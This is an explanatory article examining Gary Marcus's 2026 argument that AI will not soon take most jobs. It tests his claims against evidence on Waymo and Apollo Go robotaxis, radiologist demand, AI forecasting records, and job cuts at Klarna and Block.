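# Gary Marcus's argument that AI will not take your job yet

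## What Gary Marcus argued in Fortune in April 2026

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. On April 1, 2026, Fortune published his short article *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)*, in which he argued that AI would not soon replace most workers. At the time, some heads of AI companies were forecasting mass unemployment, and many employers were wondering which staff they could do without.

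The worry that machines will take jobs is much older than AI. *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, a November 2026 overview in Chicago Booth Review, traces it to 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine for fear that it would turn textile workers into beggars. John Maynard Keynes named the problem "technological unemployment" in 1930. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, has revived the worry. The most relevant systems here are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

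Much of the dispute depends on what a few terms mean. A receptionist at a dental practice answers the phone, books appointments, calms nervous patients and chases unpaid bills. Each of these is a task, and the job is the whole set of tasks and responsibilities that the practice pays one person to handle. Suppose the practice buys an AI system that answers the phone and books appointments. If the receptionist stays and has more time for the people in the waiting room, that is augmentation. If the practice lets the receptionist go, that is displacement. It is also displacement if the receptionist retires and the practice doesn't hire a replacement because of the new system, even though nobody has lost a job. Exposure is an estimate of how much of the receptionist's work AI could do or speed up. An exposure of one half is compatible with any of these outcomes, so it is not a forecast of job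 loss.

Forecasters often skip that last point. According to Chicago Booth Review, they move quickly from what AI can do to what will happen in the labor market, without considering whether an employer can separate the task from the rest of the job, whether new tasks will appear, or where the savings go when AI makes something cheaper.

### The author and the audience

Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and has written six books, including *Taming Silicon Valley*. He also founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*. In AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he called large language models very useful for "auto-complete on steroids", meaning coding, brainstorming and the like. But he argued that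 nobody would make much money from them, because they are expensive to run and every company sells much the same one.

His record on the pace of progress is weaker. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, identifies a March 2022 essay by Marcus in the magazine *Nautilus* as the source of the idea that deep learning, the training method behind all of these models, had hit a wall. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and the models have improved enormously since. Most of his nine reasons concern the present, so this record does not make them bad ones, but it is a reason to look hard at anything he says about timing.

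Marcus wrote the Fortune article for managers. It opens with employers under pressure to "ditch employees", as investors and chief executives dream of lower costs and every chief information officer is pushed to produce an AI plan. He advises them to stop trying to replace people and to find ways for AI to help the staff they already have. *On employment, don’t panic*, the newsletter post in which he presented the article, adds a "parallel lesson" for employees, which is not to panic, "at least not yet". Its subtitle warns that things will get wild, but probably not immediately.

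### The nine reasons

In Marcus's order and on his account:

1. Experts have often been badly wrong about AI, as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was about radiologists in 2016 and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was about driverless cars in 2012.
2. Big technology companies want people to believe that they have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and their warnings about jobs may serve to drive up their valuations.
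3. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found in its own research that actual use of AI at work is a tiny fraction of what AI could do in theory.
4. Current AI is "jagged", good at some things and bad at others, and because a task is not a job it can seldom replace a whole person.
5. Current models still have trouble beyond language, while many office jobs involve charts, blueprints, maps and other images.
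6. Most physical work, from plumbing to nursing, goes well beyond what current AI can do.
7. Many layoffs that employers or commentators attribute to AI have other causes, such as poor financial results or earlier overhiring.
8. Some layoffs that employers attribute to AI do not last, a pattern Marcus calls the "Klarna Effect" after the payments company (which, as Fortune later corrected, had frozen hiring and laid nobody off).
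9. AI has so far had a modest effect on productivity, and most companies are not getting large returns on what they spend on it.

Marcus's reasons are of three kinds. Failed predictions and the companies' interest in hype are grounds for distrusting forecasters, which make their warnings less credible but don't show that they are false. Jaggedness, trouble with tasks beyond language and the difficulty of physical work are limits of the technology itself. The remaining reasons, from Anthropic's usage figures to the modest returns, describe what employers had and had not done by early 2026.

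### How strong the claim is

Marcus qualifies his argument in ways a quick reader could miss. The word "yet" is in brackets in both the headline and the print issue's version, "9 reasons not to freak out (yet) about AI". In his fifth reason, he concedes that AI is likely to displace workers "in some professions and not others", but says it will more often augment jobs. At the end, he accepts that all this could change and "probably someday it will", though most likely not before "more radical advances in AI, which could be a decade or more away".

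Marcus wrote "could be" in that last clause, so he did not rule out radical advances as early as 2028. The clause is the least supported part of the article, because none of the nine reasons is about how fast AI will improve. The closest argument for the decade is that other people's predictions have come true late or not at all, but that record does not show how late the next one will be.

A few days later, Wilkins presented a stronger version of the argument on the technology site Futurism. His article, *AI Expert Says It’s Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI*, summed it up as showing that AI "isn’t coming for anyone’s job anytime soon". In the Fortune article, Marcus applies the words "anytime soon" to plumbers, carpenters, nurses, chefs and similar workers. Extending the claim to everybody contradicts what he concedes about some professions. Wilkins mentions neither that concession nor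 Marcus's remark that things will probably change someday. The Futurism article also includes a finding by Anthropic's researchers of "no systematic increase in unemployment for highly exposed workers since late 2022". The finding is real, but it is not in the Fortune article, where Marcus relies on Anthropic's usage figures.

Wilkins also contrasted the article with public opinion, opening with a survey from the think tank Data for Progress in which most US voters thought AI was likely to raise unemployment. Marcus does not mention the survey in Fortune. The two positions are closer than this contrast suggests. If AI displaced workers in only a handful of professions, unemployment might well rise, and both the voters and Marcus would have been right.

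### Three claims to test

Marcus's argument can be divided into three claims to check against evidence: that there will be no mass displacement soon, that current AI cannot do most whole jobs, and that only radical advances would change this.

Figures on employment, hiring and layoffs are the most direct evidence about mass displacement. Because Marcus gives no threshold or date, they can count against him more strongly than for him. A sharp rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers during 2026 would have been strong evidence against him, but a year without one is only weak evidence for him, since someone who expects mass displacement to start in 2029 would have predicted the same.

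Researchers can test whether current AI can do whole jobs by giving real work to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human help. Marcus cites one such test, the Remote Labor Index, in which agents adequately completed less than 4.5% of the work. In April 2026, "current" referred to the models of that spring, but a reader in December will take it to mean much newer ones. The claim could have been true when Marcus made it and have weakened since.

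The claim about employment does not follow from the claim about ability. Suppose a chain of dental practices has ten receptionists, and AI handles 40% of each one's work. AI still can't do any receptionist's whole job, but if the total amount of work stays the same, six people can do what remains, and four jobs are at risk. Whether the chain cuts them depends on things Marcus does not discuss in the article, such as whether cheaper service brings in more patients and whether the remaining work divides neatly among six people. So "tasks aren't jobs" is a good argument that whole occupations won't disappear, but a much weaker one that staffs won't shrink. The inference can also fail in the other direction, because AI might become able to do a whole job years before employers trust it to.

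The claim about radical advances is the hardest to test, because Marcus does not say what would count as one. If any improvement large enough to displace workers could be called "radical" after the fact, nothing could refute the claim. Marcus probably means that bigger and better-trained versions of today's language models will not be enough, but that some new kind of system might be. This would fit his other writing, since Fortune's list of his articles includes one from February 2025 on the failure of "pure scaling" (making models larger and feeding them more data) to produce AGI. If this reading is right, mass displacement by direct descendants of the 2026 models would prove him wrong, however impressive those descendants were.

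### What Marcus has said since April

His next piece for Fortune, written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques in May 2026, was about AI legislation. Since April, he has written about jobs and the future of AI mainly in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, and has kept the same position, with some shifts of emphasis.

Marcus's view of motives in the AI industry shifted between April and September. In April he suggested that executives who warn about jobs may simply want higher valuations. In September Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that talk of doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time they hear it. This is close to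 the second of the nine reasons. That month he also accepted that at least some people at these companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. This does not prove that the warnings about jobs are sincere, but it makes a purely cynical explanation harder to hold. In the same post Marcus wrote that machines are not superintelligent, "though presumably true eventually", which matches the "someday" of the Fortune article.

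Marcus's most direct later statement on employment is a parenthetical remark in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), dated October 24. He listed possible damage to the job market among the technology's harms, adding that the effects had "mercifully" been "more modest than some people expected". He gave no figures, but including jobs on the list shows that he does not take the effect on them to be zero or harmless. He judged that one could easily argue generative AI had been a net detriment to society so far, and he saw a chance that it would "pull down the entire economy". A financial crash would put people out of work even if no machine did their jobs, so anyone who later looks for signs of displacement in the employment figures would have to separate the two causes.

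That financial worry takes up most of *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), which Marcus posted on November 13. In it, he repeated two of the nine reasons, the lack of returns and the Klarna effect, which he now described as companies rehiring people after extravagant claims about AI. He allowed that some future AI may be better, "but we are not there yet". He also admitted that he had been wrong about high valuations, which had lasted a lot longer than he expected.

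A week later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof may be a radical advance, which makes it a harder test of Marcus's view. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it changes little outside mathematics. He wrote that AGI would not have needed a gifted mathematician to guide it for months. The work also relied on Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that a large community built over years. Business, biology and robotics have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over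 Garry Kasparov, which astonished people but did not generalize to much else.

The point about checking is the strongest part of this, and Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods of this kind would help mathematics more than other fields. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use for office work and programming. Programmers can test much of their code automatically, though less completely than Lean checks a proof, and coding is the use of generative AI that Marcus most readily praises. If AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result, software is one of the first places to look for job displacement, though Marcus does not draw that conclusion.

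## Predictions of replacement since 2012: drivers and radiologists

The two predictions behind Marcus's first reason, Brin's about driverless cars and Hinton's about radiologists, failed for different reasons. Driverless cars took far longer to work than Brin expected. Software that reads medical images did arrive, but hospitals kept looking for more radiologists.

### Driverless cars since 2012

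Marcus writes that Brin promised in 2012 "that driverless cars would be ubiquitous by 2017". This paraphrase overstates what Brin said. When California's governor signed a law on driverless cars in September 2012, Brin said that you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience them. That was a promise of access within five years, and it was still too early. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

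Waymo's service stayed small for several years and then grew quickly. It was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to Oh (*Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* puts the figure at 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in late March 2026, a few days before Marcus's article came out.

Marcus called driverless vehicles "a limited experiment, available in only a small number of fair-weather cities". For the United States in April, he was right about the cities, if "fair-weather" means "without regular snow". TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) lists Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. None of these has a hard winter, though several get violent rain. Waymo's *Creating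 an all-weather Driver* (2025) lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions the cars could already handle, with snow still in development. "Limited experiment" was already out of date, because Waymo was selling about two million rides a month.

Waymo may not be a good business yet. The Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division also includes other companies, so Waymo's own loss could be smaller.

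By December the description fits less well. Waymo opened to the public in San Diego, Tampa and Denver in September, which brought it to 14 cities according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hong gives 15 at the end of October, with 15 more "up next", while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 "operating areas" in mid-November. The totals probably differ because some sources count cities and others count metropolitan areas. Denver has snowy winters, and so does Detroit, where Waymo began testing cars without drivers in October, according to Kast and Grainer (2026) in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*.

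However, most of Waymo's cars are still in places with mild winters. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only a few dozen in Denver. It won't be clear until the spring of 2027 whether Waymo can run a full service through a northern winter.

Growth in rides has also slowed. In November Waymo was still reporting "more than half a million" rides a week, as it had in March. That phrase could hide substantial growth, but the California regulator's data, which Hubbard (2026) analyzed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, suggest a slowdown too. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the peak in April. Nearly half of the miles its cars drove in California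 that quarter were without a passenger. On these figures, Waymo will almost certainly miss its target of more than a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026.

Repeated failures on freeways are one cause of the slowdown. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes the state's Department of Motor Vehicles as calling the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department banned the service on November 11, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. Waymo had done the same in May after similar incidents, and Hubbard found that rides in California dipped during that pause.

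Yet Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. Over more than 270 million miles, the company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, warned Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by a somewhat different product. Even if the figure holds up, a car can be safer than people on average and still fail at something most people find easy, such as obeying a line of traffic cones. Regulators respond to such failures, and a good average record isn't enough to return the car to the freeway.

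Marcus's sentence also leaves out the rest of the world. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, has carried paying passengers in Wuhan without drivers since August 2022. At the end of March 2026, just before Marcus's article, several of its cars stopped abnormally and the company suspended paid rides across the city. In November it was running road tests in one district to prepare for a return in stages, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Elsewhere the service grew. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that Apollo Go's driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in a single quarter, that it doubled its fleet in Dubai, where it runs a commercial driverless service, and that it is testing in London and Hong Kong. Baidu gives a total of 30 cities, but 虎嗅网 notes that they are at very different stages and that some have only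 tests. Waymo plans to open in London and Tokyo. Passengers can therefore pay for a driverless ride in at least three countries, and in many more cities than Marcus's article suggests, though still in a small minority of the world's cities.

None of these figures measures what has happened to taxi and ride-hailing drivers. If a full-time driver gives two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California would roughly equal the work of 4,500 drivers. Drivers have probably lost less work than that, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. Many ride-hailing drivers also work part-time and choose their hours, so displacement might appear first as longer waits between passengers and lower earnings, which an employment count would miss. Waymo also still relies on remote staff, who helped its cars in California about 162,000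 times in the third quarter, or roughly four times per 100 rides.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made his remark at a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, and Chicago Booth Review quotes it at greater length than Marcus does. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down. After saying that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, he added, "It might be 10 years, but we’ve got plenty of radiologists already." Marcus leaves out that sentence, which moves the deadline from 2021 to 2026. The later deadline makes the prediction a little less wrong, but it is still wrong.

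The remark combined a forecast about technology with career advice. The forecast has been fairly accurate. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, has cleared for sale. They spot possible tumors, flag urgent scans, measure organs, sharpen blurry images and help to draft reports. Chicago Booth Review concludes that Hinton "was not wrong in terms of the technology". That conclusion is a bit generous, since the number of products doesn't show that any of them reads scans better than a radiologist.

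The advice was bad. A US radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so a student who gave up on the field in 2016 could otherwise have been practicing since about 2021, during a shortage that the American College of Radiology has called a "crisis". Chicago Booth Review reports that the backlog of scans has exceeded a month at some sites.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most scans together. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, writes that Hinton admitted the job prediction was wrong. Hinton conceded less than that to the New York Times, because if he was wrong only about the timing, he still expects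 what he predicted to happen.

Radiologists were still in high demand in 2025, despite Hinton's prediction. In Works in Progress magazine that year, Deena Mousa reported that US diagnostic radiology training programs were offering a record 1,208 places, that vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000 a year, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase was closer to 10%. The New York Times reported that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest US hospital systems, had grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400.

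These numbers refute the claim that AI would empty the profession within a decade, but they don't rule out that AI has affected it, because nobody knows how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without the software.

### Why good image reading did not remove the job

Even if a hospital buys an AI system that finds lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, as reliably as its radiologists do, someone still has to look at the rest of each scan. The patient may also have an enlarged heart or a broken rib, and the system only looks for nodules. Most of the 500 products are this narrow, so a hospital would need a great many of them to cover what one radiologist checks in a few minutes.

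Radiologists also do work other than reading images. Chicago Booth Review lists checking the scan against the patient's history, deciding how urgent the case is, communicating the result and signing the report. If a patient had the same nodule three years ago and it hasn't grown, he may need only another scan next year. If it is new, someone should call his doctor that day. According to Mousa, a study of radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

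The system may also do worse at this hospital than it did in its maker's tests. John Zech and colleagues found this problem in 2018 in software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the software performed significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied its training data. It could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was far more common among patients at one hospital than at the others. The software could therefore use the hospital as a clue, which would not help it anywhere else. A careful buyer will test a new tool on local patients and keep a person checking it, which uses up some of the hours the tool saves.

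Regulation and liability also slow the replacement of radiologists. The FDA clears a product for a stated purpose, such as moving a scan with a possible bleed to the front of the queue, and that clearance does not allow the maker to sell it as a substitute for a radiologist. The person who signs a report answers for it if a patient sues. If software read scans alone, the hospital, the maker or an insurer would have to accept that risk. Until one of them does, a hospital needs a radiologist's signature even on scans that the software reads perfectly, and a radiologist who could be sued over a missed tumor is likely to check the image too.

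The last part of the explanation is demand for scans, which has little to do with the limits of AI. Chicago Booth Review attributes the shortage of radiologists partly to an aging population, which needs more scans. AI may add to the demand, since doctors tend to order more of a test when it becomes faster or cheaper. If a hospital with a month's backlog starts reading scans faster, it will first clear the backlog, and it has no reason to dismiss anyone while it does so.

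Some of these obstacles will last longer than others. Better models may generalize better and check for everything at once, and legislators or insurers could at any time change who bears the risk. But an aging population will keep raising demand for decades. The cost of putting a new system into use also slows adoption, both in medicine and well beyond it. In *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026), Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech research group at MIT, argues that these fixed costs favor large firms and that AI may affect most occupations gradually rather than as a sudden shock.

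### A worked example of tasks, demand and jobs

How much this affects employment depends on the share of the work that AI saves and the growth in demand. The following example uses invented figures.

A hospital employs 20 radiologists, who each work 40 hours a week, or 800 hours in all. Reading scans takes half of that time, 400 hours. AI then halves the reading time to 200 hours. The other duties still take 400 hours, so the same caseload now needs 600 hours, which is 25% less, or the work of 15 radiologists. But if the caseload grows by a third, the hospital needs 600 × 4/3 = 800 hours, and all 20 keep their jobs.

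More generally, let *r* be the share of hours that go to reading, *s* the share of reading time that AI saves, and *g* the growth in the caseload. If the other duties grow in step with the caseload, the hours needed, as a fraction of the original hours, are:

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *r* × *s*)

Employment stays the same when this equals 1. With Mousa's figure of 36% for *r*, halving the reading time saves 18% of all hours, and a 22% rise in the caseload would offset that saving.

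| What AI does | Caseload | Radiologists needed |
|---|---|---|
| Halves reading time | unchanged | 15 |
| Halves reading time | 10% larger | 16.5 |
| Halves reading time | a third larger | 20 |
| Does all the reading | unchanged | 10 |
| Does all the reading | twice as large | 20 |
| Saves 90% of all hours | unchanged | 2 |
| Saves 90% of all hours | ten times as large | 20 |
| Does every task | any size | 0 |

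If demand does not grow, the radiologists are in the same position as the dental receptionists, and in the mildest case AI removes five jobs' worth of work. The hospital might dismiss five people, but it could also leave posts empty when people retire, shorten everyone's hours, or let radiologists spend longer with patients and other doctors. If AI does every task, demand no longer matters, because additional scans require no work from radiologists.

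As AI saves more of the hours an occupation's work takes, the growth in demand needed to protect jobs rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Demand has to grow by a third when AI saves a quarter of the hours, double when it saves half, and grow tenfold when it saves 90%. An occupation could therefore keep its numbers, or even expand, through many years of steady automation and then shrink fast as AI took over the last tasks. For this reason, ten good years for radiologists are weaker evidence about the next ten than they seem.

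The model leaves out several things that could change the result. Checking the AI's output takes time, which reduces the saving. New duties may appear. Cheaper scans may raise the caseload, in which case *s* and *g* are not independent.

Driving is nearly all of a taxi driver's job, so once a car can drive itself on every road and in all weather, more demand for rides will not bring back human drivers. Drivers are protected for now because self-driving cars work only in some places, and not on freeways. Marcus's distinction between tasks and jobs therefore supports his argument much better for radiologists than for drivers.

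### What the failed predictions are worth as evidence

Marcus's two examples show that capability can arrive later than experts expect, and that replacement can come later still, or not at all. They don't show that today's forecasts expect change too soon. Marcus chose them because they failed, and a list of failures can't show how often forecasters are wrong, or in which direction. Estimating that would require a set of forecasts that people wrote down in advance, scored whether or not they came true. Brin's case is also awkward for sceptics, because someone who concluded in 2017 that driverless taxis were a fantasy would have been right for a few years and then increasingly wrong.

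Benjamin Todd, a writer who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, compared predictions for the previous 18 months with what had happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026). He checked his own predictions and those of several other groups. The most formal ones came from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. LEAP puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

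| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
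| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on both tests in the table, but his forecasts were still far too low. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. He reckoned you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

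The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", so he was also one of the experts who have been badly wrong about AI.

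Todd's scoring has weaknesses. It is informal, with no single rule for turning a forecast and an outcome into a score, and only five of his own forecasts were formal. Three of those fell within his stated range, and the other two were too low. The measures are also not independent, since one unexpectedly fast trend would raise all the test scores together. Computers can check answers most easily in mathematics and programming, so these areas probably show AI at its best. Todd may also have been too optimistic in one forecast, that the total revenue of the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

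Another set of forecasts suggests that "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median answers in a survey with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the actual result was 72.6%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasters did well on the whole, but their clear misses were also underestimates. Neither comparison found the general tendency to overestimate AI that Marcus's first reason would lead a reader to expect.

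Most of the forecasters Todd looked at, including Todd himself, did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or jobs by late 2026, and he agrees that it has had none. They were roughly right about the economy even though they expected too little of the technology. Their record therefore supports what Marcus wrote about the present, but not his reason for it. Todd's six-to-18-month rule is also of limited use for predicting job losses, because he derived it from forecasts of what AI would be able to do. The past ten years in radiology show that employers' need for people can follow a very different timetable.

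## Klarna, Block and other job cuts attributed to AI, 2024 to 2026

Marcus's seventh and eighth reasons are about employers who say AI has already let them manage with fewer people. He cites Block, the American payments company that Jack Dorsey runs, as an example of layoffs with another cause, and Klarna, a Swedish company that lets online shoppers pay later, as an example of layoffs that don't last.

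### Klarna from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Klarna laid off about 700 people, a tenth of its staff, and cited inflation and economic uncertainty rather than AI, according to The Next Web's *Klarna deepens automation fears* (2024). In December 2023 it froze hiring for everyone except engineers, this time citing productivity gains from AI.

In a February 2024 press release, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna said its new assistant, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. According to Klarna, this was two-thirds of its customer service chats and "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11.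 A press officer told Shibu, a reporter at Entrepreneur, that the assistant had no connection with the 2022 layoffs, which also numbered 700.

Klarna's figure of 700 is an estimate of how many agents would be needed to do the chatbot's work, not a count of people who lost work. It implies that each agent would handle about 3,300 chats a month, or one every three minutes, which is possible only if agents handle several chats at once or many chats are very short. Fortune (2024) noted that August that Klarna outsourced its customer service, so any agents the chatbot made unnecessary worked for contractors, and their departure would not show in Klarna's own headcount.

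That headcount was falling anyway, because Klarna did not replace most of the people who left.

| Date | Employees | Klarna's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 5,527 | That year's layoffs were due to the economy |
| August 2024 | about 3,800 | No layoffs because of AI, now or later |
| December 2024 | about 3,500 | AI could ultimately replace all jobs |
| November 2025 | 2,907 | The assistant does the work of 853 agents |
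| February 2026 | about 3,000 | Fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, without layoffs |

Klarna gave UKTN its assurance about layoffs, reported in *Klarna replaces over 1,000 roles with AI in ‘attrition’ downsizing* (2024). Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later stated the policy more bluntly on Bloomberg Television: "we’re simply not recruiting, which means that we can avoid doing layoffs" (HRreview, *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief*).

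Siemiatkowski reversed course in May 2025, telling Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost when organizing its customer service, which resulted in "lower quality". He now wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes the hiring that followed as a trial in which people log in and work remotely, "in an Uber-type of setup". Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced human agents Klarna still used, so they were mainly meant to take over from contractors rather than from the chatbot.

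Within two weeks Siemiatkowski was saying that Klarna had not turned against AI, as March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. In June he told a London audience that "two things can be true at the same time" and presented human service as something for VIPs, according to Davis (2025) in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*.

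### Fortune's correction

In the first version of the Fortune article, Marcus wrote that Klarna had "proudly made massive AI layoffs only to reverse them", and that it had needed "real humans" again after 11 months. Fortune then added a correction stating that Klarna had frozen hiring rather than laid off workers whose jobs AI could do. According to the corrected text, Klarna resumed hiring in the spring of 2025, more than 14 months after the press release. Wilkins repeated the 11-month figure on Futurism.

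The two-sentence correction weakens the eighth reason more than its brevity suggests, because Klarna is the only company Marcus names there. Without layoffs at Klarna, the "Klarna Effect" is misnamed and the article contains no example of it, though such cases may well exist.

### Did AI fail at Klarna?

Siemiatkowski's admission about quality is evidence for Marcus's argument, since chief executives seldom volunteer that their decisions had bad results. It also casts doubt on the earlier claim that customers were just as satisfied with the chatbot. Kate Leggett, an industry analyst, said Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

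But Klarna used the assistant more after the reversal than before it. The table's figure of 853 agents is higher than the original 700, and Klarna put the savings at $60 million. Its business also grew while its staff shrank. Revenue reached $1.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier, according to AlgeriaTech. In the third quarter it was up 12%, with a smaller net loss (Retail-News' *Payment* (2026)). Klarna seems to be settling on AI for most inquiries and people for customers who want them or have harder problems.

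It is less clear how much AI reduced Klarna's workforce. Siemiatkowski has said that headcount fell from 7,400 to about 3,000, but Klarna had only 5,527 employees at the end of 2022, so more than 40% of that fall came before the assistant existed. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Siemiatkowski, about 200 people at Klarna were using AI for their core work. By then the company had shrunk by about 2,000 people in two years. AI can remove work without the remaining staff using it much, as a chatbot does, but Klarna's chatbot mostly replaced the work of contractors. A good part of the decline was probably ordinary cost cutting at a company that had been losing money. Klarna also listed its shares in New York in September 2025, so it had good reason to emphasize efficiency to investors.

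Klarna's plans suggest that it will keep shrinking but still hire. Fortune (2026) reports that about 20% of its staff leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, its workforce would fall from 3,000 to 1,920 in two years. To have just under 2,000 employees in 2030, it would therefore need to fill roughly half of the posts that fall vacant.

Klarna's employees have benefited from the staff reduction so far. Their average pay rose from $126,000 in 2022 to $203,000 in late 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. The people who lose out are those Klarna would otherwise have hired, and they don't know who they are. Klarna is therefore, if anything, an example of modest job displacement, although Marcus uses it as evidence against displacement.

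### Block and AI-washing

On February 26, 2026, five weeks before Marcus's article, Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs from a workforce of more than 10,000. Dorsey told shareholders that the business was strong. To explain the cuts, he said that AI tools, together with smaller and flatter teams, had changed what it takes to run a company. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Block's shares rose by more than 20% in after-hours trading.

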